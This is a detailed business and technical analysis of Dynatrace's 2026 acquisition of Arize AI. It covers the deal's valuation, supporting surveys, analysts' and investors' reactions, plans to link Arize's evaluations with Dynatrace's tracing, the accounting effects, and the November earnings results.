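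The forecast is therefore a poor guide to what Arize could earn. But Arize would need only 1.3% of a $10 billion market to reach ARR of $133 million, or 5.3% if the market were a quarter of that size. The purchase could pay off even if Dynatrace's forecast proved far too high, as long as Arize kept growing quickly.

### Dynatrace's two surveys

To support the purchase, Dynatrace also cited two surveys it had commissioned from the research firm Y2 Analytics. Both found demand for tools to monitor AI, but neither tested whether companies wanted to buy them from a single supplier.

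Dynatrace's *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey Y2 conducted in November and December 2025 of 919 senior people responsible for agent projects at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. When Dynatrace explained the purchase in August, it cited the 51% who had trouble managing and monitoring agents, but not the 52% who named security, privacy or compliance as a barrier. The one-point difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 919, but Arize's evaluators address the monitoring problem much more directly than the security one.

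Dynatrace concluded from the survey that enterprises "are not stalling because they doubt AI". The survey was very unlikely to find otherwise, because its respondents were all in charge of agent projects, which excluded companies that had decided agents weren't worth the trouble.

Other results from the same survey make the need for a new product look less urgent. Of the organisations surveyed, 69% already used observability when deploying agents, and 54% used it during development, where Dynatrace was weakest. To check their agents' work, 50% tested the quality of the data, 47% had people review the output and 41% monitored for drift or anomalies. These figures could mean that many companies were ready for better tools, but they could equally mean that many were managing with what they had.

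Dynatrace's description of the sample also contains a small error. Its respondent counts for the United States, Latin America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia Pacific add up to 948, which is 29 too many. The difference is too small to change the main results much.

Dynatrace (2026) published the other survey, of site reliability and platform engineering, on 25 August, twelve days after the agreement, and said the findings "point to why" it wanted Arize. The interviews, which Y2 had finished in January, covered leaders, managers and supervisors at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Both surveys had exactly 919 respondents, though they set different requirements for respondents' jobs and the size of their employers. That may be a coincidence, but if many of the same people answered both, the surveys together are weaker evidence than two separate samples would be.

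Dynatrace concluded from this survey that demand for AI evaluation was "outpacing the tools built to handle it", citing the 67% of site reliability engineers who put monitoring AI models first. But 58% already used AI-powered tools to monitor models' performance and accuracy, the most common use of those tools. The two figures are fairly close, and neither measures whether the existing tools were good enough.

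The platform engineers' trouble integrating tools is better evidence for Dynatrace's case. McConnell has also described a customer with 16 observability tools, according to Constellation Research. The acquisition would help such companies only once the two products worked together, because until then Arize would be one more tool for them to connect.

The Omdia survey that TechTarget cited is more relevant to the price. About half of its respondents wanted a single platform, but they did not have to say how much they would pay for it.

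### Building, partnering or buying

Dynatrace could instead have developed its own evaluation product further. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, $915 million would pay for a team of 200 for 15 years. Dynatrace could also have studied much of what Arize had built, because anyone can read the code of Phoenix and the OpenInference conventions, although Phoenix's licence restricts how another company may use its code.

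The main argument against building a product was the time it would take. NAND Research points out that Arize's team had several years of experience in a field where Dynatrace would have started far behind. Datadog already sold a competing product, and Cisco had bought Galileo in April. In a market growing by 40 to 50% a year, a two-year delay would let competitors roughly double their sales before Dynatrace entered. Customers who have built their test sets and trained their judges in one product also have a reason to stay with it.

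Dynatrace could not have copied Arize's standing among developers as easily, because its own sales staff deal mostly with operations departments. MT Newswires reported that the investment bank RBC Capital Markets counted better access to developers, the open-source community and young AI companies among the deal's benefits. The value of that access depends on how many people who download Phoenix later pay for Arize AX. Neither company has published that number, but Arize's ARR of about $41 million suggests that it was small compared with Phoenix's two million downloads a month.

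In its announcement, Dynatrace calls Arize the only platform that is both native to open source and independent of any one AI framework or model provider. Langfuse is a counterexample, and its licence is more open than that of Arize's Phoenix.

A partnership would have been much cheaper than either course. Arize already accepted OpenTelemetry data, so the two companies could have connected their products and sold them side by side. But Arize could then have worked as closely with Dynatrace's competitors, or sold itself to one of them. Neither company has said whether another buyer was interested, so it is impossible to tell how much of the price Dynatrace paid to keep Arize away from a rival.

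Buying Arize was thus the quickest way for Dynatrace to get a mature product and the only sure way to keep it. Whether that was worth $915 million is harder to say. The price is easiest to justify if AI teams choose their tools in the next year or two and then stay with them. NAND Research, however, predicts that companies will reconsider their 2026 choices within 18 to 24 months. If they do, Dynatrace will have to win many of Arize's customers again before it could have recovered the purchase price, even with Arize's ARR growing at 50% a year.

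### Analysts and the share price

Most analysts approved of the purchase. Mike Ni of Constellation Research saw it as an attempt to acquire the "decision trace", his term for a record of what an AI system decided, whether the decision was right and what changed as a result. Ni argues that whoever holds this record controls how companies improve their agents and, increasingly, whether they trust those agents enough to automate more work. For Dynatrace's investors, this would make Arize worth more than its sales alone suggest. Ni's argument depends on one supplier being able to keep the record to itself, which open formats such as OpenInference make less likely.

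RBC expected the purchase to speed up Dynatrace's organic growth and contribute to margins over time. It thought each company could sell its products to the other's customers, and that Arize filled gaps in Dynatrace's plans, including evaluating language models and detecting drift and hallucinations. RBC also warned of the risk in integrating the two businesses. It kept its "outperform" rating and a price target of $59, 19% above Friday's price.

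NAND Research thought Arize would make Dynatrace a stronger competitor, but that any lead would be brief because the largest observability companies were all moving in the same direction. It also expected selling to be difficult at first, because Datadog and Splunk could show customers agent monitoring that was already part of their platforms, while Dynatrace would have to sell a plan for combining two products. The firm was still confident about the integration because Dynatrace had successfully absorbed smaller specialists before. That record offers limited reassurance, since Dynatrace had owned DevCycle and Bindplane for only a few months and Arize's implied ARR was three times Bindplane's. NAND Research discloses that it does business with many technology companies, possibly including those it wrote about.

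A commentary for investors on the trading site Webull, written while the purchase was pending, was also mixed. It said the planned purchase and the investment bank Morgan Stanley's upgrade of Dynatrace's shares supported the view that AI would increase demand for observability. But it cautioned that neither removed the risks of Dynatrace's dependence on large contracts, whose timing is hard to predict.

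The stock market reacted mildly. Dynatrace's shares stood at $49.96 after its results of 5 August, according to *Dynatrace二季度营收超预期 AI驱动三大增长领域* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. The company held its call about the purchase at 8:30 a.m. on 13 August, an hour before trading began in New York, and the shares closed that day at $50.75. During Friday's trading they fell 1.9% to $49.78, which took about $280 million off the company's market value. That is almost a third of the price of Arize, but software shares often move by 2% in a day without any news, and the price was almost the same as it had been after the results.

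## Joining the two products: the plan and its difficulties

Arize's customers could already evaluate their agents, and Dynatrace's could already monitor the systems that agents run on, so the purchase can help either group mainly by connecting the two. Dynatrace described its plan for this in August but gave no dates. An engineer investigating an agent's bad answer would be able to trace it from the prompt and the model down to the application and the machine, and see quality scores next to latency, errors and cost. Dynatrace also plans to link an agent's success or failure to a business result, such as a completed sale, and to feed problems found in live use back into developers' tests.

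By early December 2026, customers could use some parts of this, mostly parts that one of the companies had already built.

| Part of the plan | Usable in early December 2026 | Still a promise |
|---|---|---|
| One trace across both products | Both accept OpenInference and OpenTelemetry spans, so the same trace ID can appear in each | A single investigation from the answer to the machine |
| Scores beside infrastructure data | An Arize AX entry in Dynatrace's catalogue of add-ons | Scores, human feedback and regression tests shown with errors, resource use and cost |
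| A map linking agents and infrastructure | Dynatrace's own map of services and machines | Arize's findings linked to the services on that map and to business results |
| A route from live failures to test sets | Within Arize, for failures that Arize recorded | The same route for problems that Dynatrace detects |

Dynatrace's catalogue lists Arize AX as a recent addition for analysing the traces, latency and evaluations of AI applications "through Arize OpenInference data". This entry is the most direct sign of joint work. It shows that data can move between the products, but not how closely they work together.

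Dynatrace also tells customers in its documentation to evaluate their applications with Arize AX, and is retiring dt-evals and the Evaluations tab in its own AI application. Some customers may be worse off at first. According to Dynatrace, dt-evals stored each score as a span beside the answer being evaluated, with a label and an explanation. The old tool was less capable than Arize's, but its scores were already in the same place as the infrastructure data. Customers who move to AX have to bring their scores back into Dynatrace to see them alongside that data.

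### How one trace reaches both products

When an agent calls another service over the web, its instrumentation can add a header named `traceparent` to the request. The header contains the trace ID, the ID of the span that made the call, and a marker for whether the caller is recording the trace. The receiving service uses the two IDs to link its spans to the trace, and passes a new header to any service it calls. The format is a public web standard, so services monitored by different companies' products can share a trace.

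Developers can then send the agent's spans to both Arize and Dynatrace. The two products work best with different field names, but Dynatrace documents three ways to change OpenInference names to OpenTelemetry's. The instrumentation can write the OpenTelemetry names itself, a relay program called a collector can convert the names on the way, or Dynatrace's own pipeline can convert them on arrival. Since August, Arize has converted OpenTelemetry names to OpenInference's. The trace ID is the same in both products, so an engineer who finds a bad answer in one can search for the same request in the other.

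The trace breaks wherever a program doesn't pass on the ID. An old service without instrumentation may ignore the header, and a message queue carries the ID only if a developer puts it in the message. A model provider usually returns the model's output without any spans from its own machines, so the call appears as one step. Two kinds of instrumentation in the same program can also start separate traces for one request if they do not share the current ID. This last problem particularly concerns Dynatrace's existing customers, because many already run OneAgent. In *Arize AX AI Acquisition & Integration Roadmap for Dynatrace Managed Environments*, a thread on the company's customer forum, Aboud1 asked how the new AI traces would match up with existing infrastructure traces and with Dynatrace's root-cause analysis, but the thread shows no replies.

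Sampling can also break the link between traces and scores. Suppose Dynatrace keeps 10% of a shop's traces and Arize scores 10% of its conversations. If each product samples independently at random, only about 1% of conversations have both a full trace and a score. If both apply the same rule to the trace ID, they select the same 10%.

### A support agent with old data

Suppose the demonstration shop has a support agent that tells customers where their orders are. The agent asks an order service, which normally replies in 0.2 seconds. If the service takes longer than two seconds, the application uses a copy of the order data made at midnight, so that customers always get an answer. At 2 p.m. somebody starts a large sales report that slows down the order database, and half of the agent's 600 lookups in the next hour time out. The agent then tells many customers that their orders are still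 waiting for dispatch, when they left the warehouse that morning.

An AI engineer with only Arize might notice this quickly. Her evaluator compares each reply with the shop's order history, and it can wait for a slow database because no customer is waiting for the score. She sees that the share of wrong answers rose from 1% to 16% at 2 p.m. When she opens a trace, she finds that the lookup returned "awaiting dispatch" without an error, and she may also notice that it took two seconds. But if the order service sends its spans only to Dynatrace, her trace ends at the lookup, and she cannot tell whether the fault is in the order data, the lookup or something behind it.

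An operations engineer with only Dynatrace sees the other half. The order service is slow, and Dynatrace uses its map to trace the delay to the database and the overloaded disk. The application handled every timeout as its programmers intended, so customers saw slower replies but no error messages. The engineer could reasonably decide to let the report finish.

With a shared trace ID, the engineers can sort the 600 conversations by what happened to the lookup and compare the scores:

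| Lookup | Answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time, with current data | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Timed out, with the midnight copy | 300 | 93 | 31% |
| All | 600 | 96 | 16% |

At the fast group's error rate, the slow group would have had three wrong answers instead of 93. The sales report therefore seems to have caused about 90 wrong answers in an hour, which is a good reason to run it at night. The AI engineer can also keep her prompt as it is. Neither of them could have worked out that number from one product, because the scores were in Arize and the reason for the timeouts was in Dynatrace.

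### When the link shows only a coincidence

The table shows that wrong answers and slow lookups occurred together, but not that the old data caused the errors. Orders split into several parcels may take longer to look up and also be harder for a model to describe correctly. Slow lookups would then accompany wrong answers even if the data were always current.

To test this, the engineers could have the application record in the span whether it used the midnight copy and how old the copy was. They could then rerun the 93 conversations with the order data that was correct at the time. If the agent answers properly, the old data was at fault. If it still gets the orders with several parcels wrong, it has another problem. They could also compare fast and slow lookups among single-parcel orders only.

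A link through the map is weaker than a link through a trace. The map shows that the agent depends on the order service, and the service's metrics show that it was slow between 2 and 3 p.m. Both facts apply to all 600 conversations, including the 504 with correct answers. When the trace is broken, though, the map may be all the engineers have. Dynatrace can use it to rule out services that the agent never calls, but several services that the agent does call might be slow at the same time.

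Matching by time alone is weaker still. If a company watches 2,000 metrics and each has a 1% chance of looking unusual in a given hour, about 20 will look unusual by chance in the hour when the quality score drops. An evaluator that runs some time after the conversation can also make the drop appear later than it happened, unless the chart uses the time of the answer.

Dynatrace promises that a slow upstream service will become visible as "a contributing factor", which is somewhat more than a linked record can establish by itself. It also plans to help teams investigate whether the cause lies in the model, the prompt or the infrastructure, which leaves most of the reasoning to people. Dynatrace has not committed in the plan to starting its automatic search for causes when a quality score falls, which would be a larger change to the product.

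### Turning the failure into a test

To keep the agent from repeating this mistake, the shop's engineers would add some of the 93 conversations to their test set. Copying only the customers' questions would not reproduce the mistake, because the order service would be fast again by the time the test ran, so the agent would receive current data and pass.

The test has to reproduce the conditions of the failure. An engineer can store the lookup's old result with each question and give it to the agent in place of a live lookup. She also has to decide what a good answer would have been. The agent had only the midnight copy, which didn't show that the order had left, but it could have answered that its information was from midnight and might be out of date. It needs the time of the copy to do that, so the repair begins in the application's ordinary code, which has to pass that time to the model.

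Bluebox, Dynatrace's tool for repairing software, might help join the two products. Torsten Volk of Omdia described to TechTarget an arrangement in which Dynatrace supplies the telemetry, Arize monitors and improves the model's output, and Bluebox repairs the agent using what both have found. Mark Tomlinson of FreedomPay, who was considering Bluebox, called it and Arize "a nice combination" that added to Dynatrace's record of finding and fixing faults. His view is encouraging for Dynatrace, since FreedomPay is the kind of customer it hopes will buy more. But he was speaking just after the deal was announced, so he was judging the idea rather than a working product.

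### Storing prompts twice

Sending AI traces to two products can produce a great deal of data. Because each model call usually stores the whole, growing prompt, a trace contains the same text many times. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of *a* tokens, adds *b* tokens at each step, and calls the model *n* times. The prompts in its trace then contain:

total tokens = *n* × *a* + *b* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

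If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each later one is 500 tokens longer, the prompts for 30 calls total 247,500 tokens, or about a megabyte of English text. The last prompt has only 15,500 tokens, though it includes everything before it. The refund agent's three calls came to 2,280 tokens, so ten times as many calls produced more than a hundred times as much text. In Arize's post on the sale, Lopatecki wrote that he expects a single business will soon run more than a million agents. If each did one such job a day, the company would record about a terabyte of prompts daily, and twice that if it kept them in both products. Compression saves much of the disk space, but monitoring companies commonly charge for the amount of data they receive, before it is compressed.

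NAND Research thinks Dynatrace has to decide how deeply to integrate Arize's data into Grail, Dynatrace's central data store. If the integration is shallow, customers will have two linked but separate products, without the full path from evaluation to operations that Dynatrace described. Moving everything into Grail would let customers search all the data together, but Arize has its own data model and interface, and NAND Research expects combining them with Dynatrace's to take several product cycles. Leaving text such as prompts in Arize and copying only scores and trace IDs to Dynatrace would be much quicker and would avoid storing that text twice.

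The firm also says that AX customers need clarity about licences, prices and the product's future. Cost was a concern even before the deal. One user wrote on PeerSpot, a business software review site, that Arize's pricing "can become a discussion once prediction volume grows". AI traces use up a Dynatrace customer's annual commitment, so a company with both products could pay twice to process the same trace. Dynatrace said in August that nothing would change immediately and that existing commitments would stay in place. Customers are therefore protected until their contracts end, but they do not know what a renewal will cost.

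### Keeping customers' messages private

The prompts are also sensitive. Dynatrace warns that many of OpenInference's Python tools record the content of prompts and replies by default, and advises developers to review what their applications send. Developers can turn this recording off, but an LLM judge then cannot score the replies because they are not stored.

A company has options between recording everything and recording nothing. It can mask names and card numbers before the data leaves its network, for example with Bindplane. It can also keep the text in a system it controls and send Dynatrace only the trace ID, the timings and the score. The engineers in the order example could still have made their table from what was sent. The judge's written explanation would also have to stay in the company's system, because it may quote the customer.

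Since 1 September, Arize has offered a Phoenix evaluator that checks conversations for personal information, including in tool calls and retrieved documents. It examines existing records, so it can find a leak but not prevent one. Joining the products makes a leak more serious, because operations staff who had only seen timings and error codes might gain access to customers' messages.

Some companies cannot send such data to an outside service. Aboud1 works with Dynatrace Managed, the version that customers run on their own machines, under strict rules on privacy and isolation. Aboud1 asked in the post whether AX would run entirely inside such an installation, whether prompts and replies could travel only through the company's own relays, and when Managed customers could try the product. Dynatrace's documented route for OpenInference data requires its hosted service, so these customers cannot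 use it. They could evaluate their agents inside their network with Phoenix, or with AX on Arize's most expensive plan, but they would then have two separate products, which the acquisition was supposed to combine.

### Different buyers

Dynatrace also has to persuade AI engineers to use its product, or at least their employers to pay for both products. A single screen for AI engineers and operations teams might suit neither group. NAND Research points out that Dynatrace doesn't usually sell to AI and data science teams. It adds that good evaluation depends on industry-specific criteria and constant adjustment, so Arize's methods will need work before they suit all of Dynatrace's customers.

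Dynatrace replies that developers can start with Phoenix and move to the full platform as their needs grow, without changing their instrumentation. Phoenix does give it many people to approach. Weston (2026), in *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations*, reports Dhinakaran's figure of more than 4,000 enterprises using Phoenix. By comparison, a little over 1,000 customers were using Dynatrace to monitor AI applications in the summer. But a company can count as a Phoenix user because one developer installed it, and that developer rarely decides which monitoring platform the whole company buys.

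### Phoenix and customers of rival products

Many companies that use Arize monitor the rest of their systems with a competitor of Dynatrace. NAND Research expects they will have to choose between moving to Dynatrace and keeping Arize as an independent layer. Keeping Arize alongside a competitor such as Datadog is technically simple. Arize tells developers that their instrumentation is not tied to AX and works with any product that accepts OpenTelemetry data.

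Customers of Dynatrace's rivals can keep Arize, but they may not be treated equally. Dynatrace has little reason to show Arize's scores as well beside Datadog's infrastructure data as beside its own. If the joint features are good, rivals' customers will have a worse version of Arize than Dynatrace's customers do, even if they lose no existing features.

Dynatrace said it "intends" to support Phoenix and contribute to the stewardship of OpenInference. It also wrote that after closing, "both will continue to operate independently". This follows the pledges to the two projects, so "both" most likely means them and not the two companies, which plan to combine their products. Dynatrace made no promise about Phoenix's licence. The current one, the Elastic License, already prevents competitors from selling Phoenix as a hosted service, so Dynatrace has less reason to tighten it than if it were more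 permissive. If Dynatrace did change the licence for future versions, users could keep running the old ones but would have to maintain them themselves.

Phoenix has so far carried on much as before. Arize released 35 versions in the 100 days after the agreement, 17 of them after the reported completion of the deal. That is about half the 74 released in the previous 100 days, but the summer was unusually busy, and Arize released 44 in the same period of 2025. Release counts are only a rough measure of the work, since some releases contain a single fix. The latest version is still under the Elastic License, and Arize still describes Phoenix as "vendor and language agnostic".

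The contents of the releases also fit that description. Between the agreement and mid-October, Arize added support for models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Meta, and for tracing Anthropic's managed agents. Phoenix can now export its own server logs in OpenTelemetry's format, which any compatible monitoring product can receive. None of the release notes from those two months lists a feature that works only with Dynatrace. Most of this work probably began before Dynatrace owned the company, so the 2027 releases will be a better test of whether Phoenix stays neutral.

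## Closing in October and the November results

Dynatrace had completed its purchase of Arize by Friday 2 October 2026, when Daws reported the completion shortly after 8 a.m. Boston time. This was within the timetable that Dynatrace gave in August.

Dynatrace's results for July to September include at most a few days of Arize's revenue and costs, and probably none. They would include several weeks of both if the deal had closed in August, as some reports suggested. The website SignalBase wrote that month that the deal "has been completed", and Constellation Research wrote on 13 August, the day of the signing, that Dynatrace had "acquired" Arize.

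The completion hardly moved Dynatrace's shares. According to Equibles, a site that collects share data, they rose 0.1% to $59.32 on 2 October, and trading volume was more than a third below normal. Investors had known the terms since August. The $59.32 close was the highest in a year and 19% above the price on the day after the companies announced the deal.

### How the purchase enters the accounts

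Under American accounting rules, a buyer has to value everything it has acquired as of the closing date. For Arize, that means its software, customer contracts, brand, cash and debts. Any part of the price above the net total is goodwill. The buyer then writes down the software and contracts over their expected useful lives, which lowers its reported profit each year. Goodwill stays at its original figure unless the acquired business loses value, in which case the buyer has to write some of it off.

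The replacement awards for Arize's staff are worth roughly $100 million, but any portion of them that employees earn by working for Dynatrace after the closing counts as pay, not as part of the purchase price. The price in Dynatrace's accounts could therefore be much closer to the $815 million in cash than to the $915 million in the headlines.

If, hypothetically, Dynatrace valued Arize's software and contracts at $210 million and wrote them down evenly over seven years, the expense would be $30 million a year. If employees earned the $100 million of awards over three years, that would add about $33 million a year. Together these costs, which the non-GAAP figures would exclude, would reduce profit after tax by about $50 million a year, a third of the $151 million that Dynatrace earned in the twelve months to June.

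The closing date also affects which balance sheet first shows the purchase. If the deal closed on 1 or 2 October, the $815 million was still on Dynatrace's balance sheet on 30 September, and a reader could easily mistake it for money available for other uses. The 31 December balance sheet will be the first certain to include Arize.

### The quarter to September

Dynatrace published its results on 3 November and held its investor call at 8 a.m., before trading began. *Dynatrace (NYSE:DT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.05 EPS* (Wallace, 2026) gives revenue of $579.9 million and adjusted earnings of 54 cents a share. Adjusted earnings are profit after interest and tax, excluding share-based pay and the other items Dynatrace excludes from its non-GAAP operating profit.

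The table compares these results with those of a year earlier, from AP's *Dynatrace* (2025), and with forecasts. The revenue forecast is Dynatrace's own, as reported in StockStory's *Dynatrace’s (NYSE:DT) Q2 CY2026 Sales Beat Estimates, Stock Jumps 10.3%* (2026), and the earnings forecast is the average of analysts' estimates.

| Measure | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Change | Expected for 2026 |
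|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $493.8 million | $579.9 million | +17% | $567.5 million |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.44 | $0.54 | +23% | $0.49 |

Arize can't have contributed much to this growth, since even a full week of its revenue would have been only about $0.6 million. Bindplane, which Dynatrace bought in the spring, probably added about $3 million, or 0.7 of the 17 percentage points. Nearly all the rest came from the business Dynatrace already had, so the quarter is a useful baseline for judging later ones.

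Arize should raise ARR all at once, because Dynatrace measures ARR on a single day. If the deal closed after 30 September, the 31 December figure will be the first to include Arize. At the growth rates considered earlier, Arize would add $34 million to $38 million to that figure. Its revenue will appear more gradually, at about $9 million a quarter.

### Why the earnings forecast fell

Dynatrace lowered its earnings forecast on the same day it reported a better quarter than analysts expected. In August it had forecast adjusted earnings of $1.97 to $1.99 a share for fiscal 2027, according to Ryder (2026), in *Dynatrace (NYSE:DT) Updates FY 2027 Earnings Guidance*. The new range was $1.88 to $1.90, as StockStory's *Why Dynatrace (DT) stock is trading lower today* (2026) reported. The midpoint fell by 9 cents, or 4.5%. Dynatrace had raised the midpoint by about 4 cents in August, so the November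 forecast was also below the spring forecast.

The cut for the months still to come was larger than 9 cents. Dynatrace earned 48 cents a share in the June quarter and 54 cents in the September quarter, $1.02 in all, which leaves 87 cents for October to March. In August, analysts' estimate of 49 cents for the September quarter would have left $1.01 for the same six months. The forecast for the second half of the year thus fell by about 14 cents, and the strong September quarter hid 5 cents of that. (The 49 cents was the analysts' figure and not Dynatrace's, so the split is approximate.)

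Those six months are also the period in which Dynatrace owns Arize. The deal's likely effect on earnings can be estimated from the company's August forecast that Arize would lower Dynatrace's operating margin for the year by 1.75 percentage points. The interest lost on the cash would reduce earnings further.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower margin: 1.75% of revenue of $2,310 million | $40.4 million |
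| Lost interest: $815 million for six months at 4% a year | $16.3 million |
| Total before tax | $56.7 million |
| After tax at 21%, the US federal rate | $44.8 million |
| Divided by 295 million shares | 15 cents a share |

The number of shares is an estimate. Dynatrace reported 304 million a year earlier, including shares that staff might still receive, and has bought back shares since then. Equibles lists 289 million shares, excluding the staff awards.

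The first step slightly overstates the loss, because part of the drop in margin comes from adding Arize's revenue. Counting only the roughly $35 million that Arize would lose in six months gives 14 cents a share, the same as the fall in the second-half forecast.

The assumptions are too uncertain to expect such a close match. If Arize lost $35 million, the cash would have earned only 3%, tax took 25% and there were 304 million shares, the purchase would reduce earnings by 12 cents a share. If the full $40.4 million came off profit, Dynatrace borrowed the whole $815 million at 6%, tax took 20% and there were 289 million shares, the reduction would be 18 cents. Even 12 cents is more than the 9-cent cut to the full-year forecast, so the purchase can account for the entire cut, and something else must have improved to keep it that small. The likely explanation is the September quarter, when earnings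 beat analysts' estimate by 5 cents a share.

The forecast for October to December supports this explanation. Dynatrace expected to earn 44 to 45 cents a share, about 9.5 cents less than in the September quarter. Some drop was normal for its forecasts. In November 2025, after a quarter in which it earned 44 cents, it forecast 40 to 42 cents for the next one, according to AP. The midpoint was 3 cents lower. Subtracting 3 cents from this year's 9.5 leaves 6.5, which is close to half of Arize's estimated 14 cents, though one earlier year is thin evidence for what is normal.

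Other combinations of causes would produce the same totals. Dynatrace may have delayed some spending from September until the winter, which would raise earnings in one quarter and lower them in the next, regardless of Arize. Arize's costs may also have been lower than Dynatrace expected in August, while the rest of the business did slightly worse. The December quarter's results will help distinguish these possibilities if Dynatrace reports Arize's costs separately.

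Revenue probably did not cause the cut. Dynatrace's revenue was $1,134 million in the first half of the year, so it needs to average $588 million a quarter in the second half to reach the midpoint of its August forecast. That is only 1.4% more than its revenue from July to September, and Arize alone will add more than the difference.

The new shares for Arize's staff should also make little difference at first. At $59.32 each, $100 million of awards comes to about 1.7 million shares, or 0.6% of Dynatrace's total. Once staff had earned all of them, the new shares would lower annual earnings per share by about a cent.

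### Free cash flow

Dynatrace also cut its forecast for adjusted free cash flow in fiscal 2027, to between $600 million and $605 million. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on equipment and similar investments. Arize's operating losses and the lost interest reduce this figure, but the $815 million did not directly reduce it, because free cash flow excludes what a company pays to buy another.

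On the same assumptions as before, those two items total $41 million to $45 million after tax. Without Arize, the forecast might have been about $645 million. This estimate is rougher than the one for earnings because cash flow also depends on when customers pay. Free cash flow in the June quarter was 55.8% of revenue, or about $309 million, more than half of the new full-year forecast. In the September quarter of 2025, it was only $28 million. If a few large customers paid in April instead of March, tens of millions of dollars could move from one financial year to the next.

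Even after the cut, Dynatrace expected about 14% more free cash flow than the $529 million it reported for fiscal 2026. This comparison may slightly overstate the increase if the "adjusted" forecast excludes one-off payments such as bankers' and lawyers' fees for the purchase.

### The fall in the shares

Dynatrace's shares were down 10.6% at $48.75 by early afternoon on 3 November. StockStory attributed the fall to the lower forecasts for earnings and cash flow, and did not mention Arize in its report. It also noted that the forecast for the December quarter was below analysts' estimates.

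The fall was too large for the purchase alone to explain. A drop of 10.6% to $48.75 implies a previous close of about $54.53, so investors lost $5.78 a share, or about $1.7 billion across 289 million shares. Arize cost $915 million, or $3.17 a share. If investors had decided Arize was worthless, that would have justified a fall of about 5.8%. Arize could account for a larger fall only if investors also expected it to keep losing money for years.

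Investors had also had most of the relevant figures since 13 August and could have worked out then that the purchase would take about 14 cents off earnings. The shares rose afterwards, reaching a high of $65.25 in October. Investors could not have known in August how the rest of the business would do. Some analysts may have waited for the closing before including Arize's losses in their estimates, which would have made the forecast for December look worse to them than it was.

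Before the results, the shares cost 27.5 times the earnings that Dynatrace forecast for the year. At that ratio, the 4.5% cut in the forecast would have lowered the price by 4.5%. The rest of the fall came from a drop in the ratio to 25.8. Investors were paying less for each dollar of expected earnings, perhaps because they had become less confident about growth after March 2027.

Dynatrace's shares often move sharply after results. They jumped 10.3% on the morning of 5 August, when the company beat analysts' estimates and raised its earnings forecast by 4 cents. They moved by more than 5% on 16 days in the year to 3 November. The shares were already falling before the November results, and at $54.53 they were 16% below October's high. Some of that fall reflected worries about the whole industry. On 8 October, technology shares fell after a report about OpenAI's revenue made investors doubt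 how quickly AI companies would earn back their spending. Dynatrace gained 2.6% in the rebound the next day.

On the morning of 4 November the shares fell another 3.4%, this time because of a competitor's forecast. StockStory's *Dynatrace, Twilio, and JFrog stocks trade down, what you need to know* (2026) explains that Datadog's third-quarter revenue was $1.20 billion, up 35% from a year earlier, but that it forecast $1.19 billion to $1.20 billion for the fourth quarter. Many of Datadog's customers pay by usage, so investors took the flat forecast as a sign that companies' use of cloud computing and AI might be growing more slowly.

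Twilio, which sells communications software, and JFrog, which sells tools for releasing software, each fell 3.2%. Neither had just bought an AI observability company, so almost all of Dynatrace's 3.4% fall probably had nothing to do with Arize. The fall also seems to have been brief, since 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dynatrace (DT) Stock Price, News & Analysis* shows a price of $46.94 at 2:48 p.m., most likely on the same day, only 0.2% below the previous close.

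That previous close, about $47, also means the shares kept falling after StockStory's report on 3 November. They ended the day down 13 to 14%, more than the 10.6% in the headlines.

Datadog's forecast is more relevant to the reasons for buying Arize than to the price. Dynatrace expects AI to increase what companies spend on observability, and Datadog, which was growing twice as fast as Dynatrace, had just forecast a quarter with no growth over the one before. But one cautious forecast is weak evidence against Dynatrace's expectation, because companies often set forecasts they expect to beat, and Datadog had beaten analysts' estimate for the third quarter by about $50 million.

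### The investor day

Dynatrace had promised to hold an investor day after these results, where it planned to explain how it would reach its "Rule of 50" target and return cash to shareholders. When Dynatrace announced the event in July, Peter Feld of Starboard said he saw opportunities for the company in sales growth, wider margins and the return of capital. StockStory's two reports on the November price falls don't include a date for the event.

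With Arize, Dynatrace's fiscal 2027 ARR growth of about 18% and margin of about 27% are likely to add up to about 45%. Dynatrace then has two years to raise the sum to 50%.

Whether Arize helps Dynatrace reach its target depends on how fast Arize grows and whether it stops losing money. Suppose the rest of Dynatrace meets the target exactly in fiscal 2029, with ARR growing 15% to $3,151 million and a 35% margin on revenue of $3,055 million. Arize starts from ARR of $41 million in March 2027.

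| Arize in fiscal 2029 | ARR growth of the whole company | Margin of the whole company | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not included | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Growing 50% a year, losing $35 million | 15.8% | 33.0% | 48.8% |
| Growing 50% a year, breaking even | 15.8% | 34.1% | 49.9% |
| Doubling every year, breaking even | 17.5% | 33.6% | 51.1% |

At 50% growth, Arize has to break even by fiscal 2029 just to keep the sum where it would have been without the purchase. By the estimate above, it lost roughly $35 million in half a year, so even an annual loss of $35 million would require halving the rate of loss. If Arize doubles its ARR every year and breaks even, it adds about a point to the sum. Dynatrace could also spend heavily on Arize's growth for longer and accept a lower margin, but Starboard had asked for a margin at least 5 points higher by fiscal 2029.

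The lower share price made the plan for returning cash slightly easier in one respect. Buybacks of $100 million would retire 2.1 million shares at $47, compared with about 1.5 million at October's high of $65.25.
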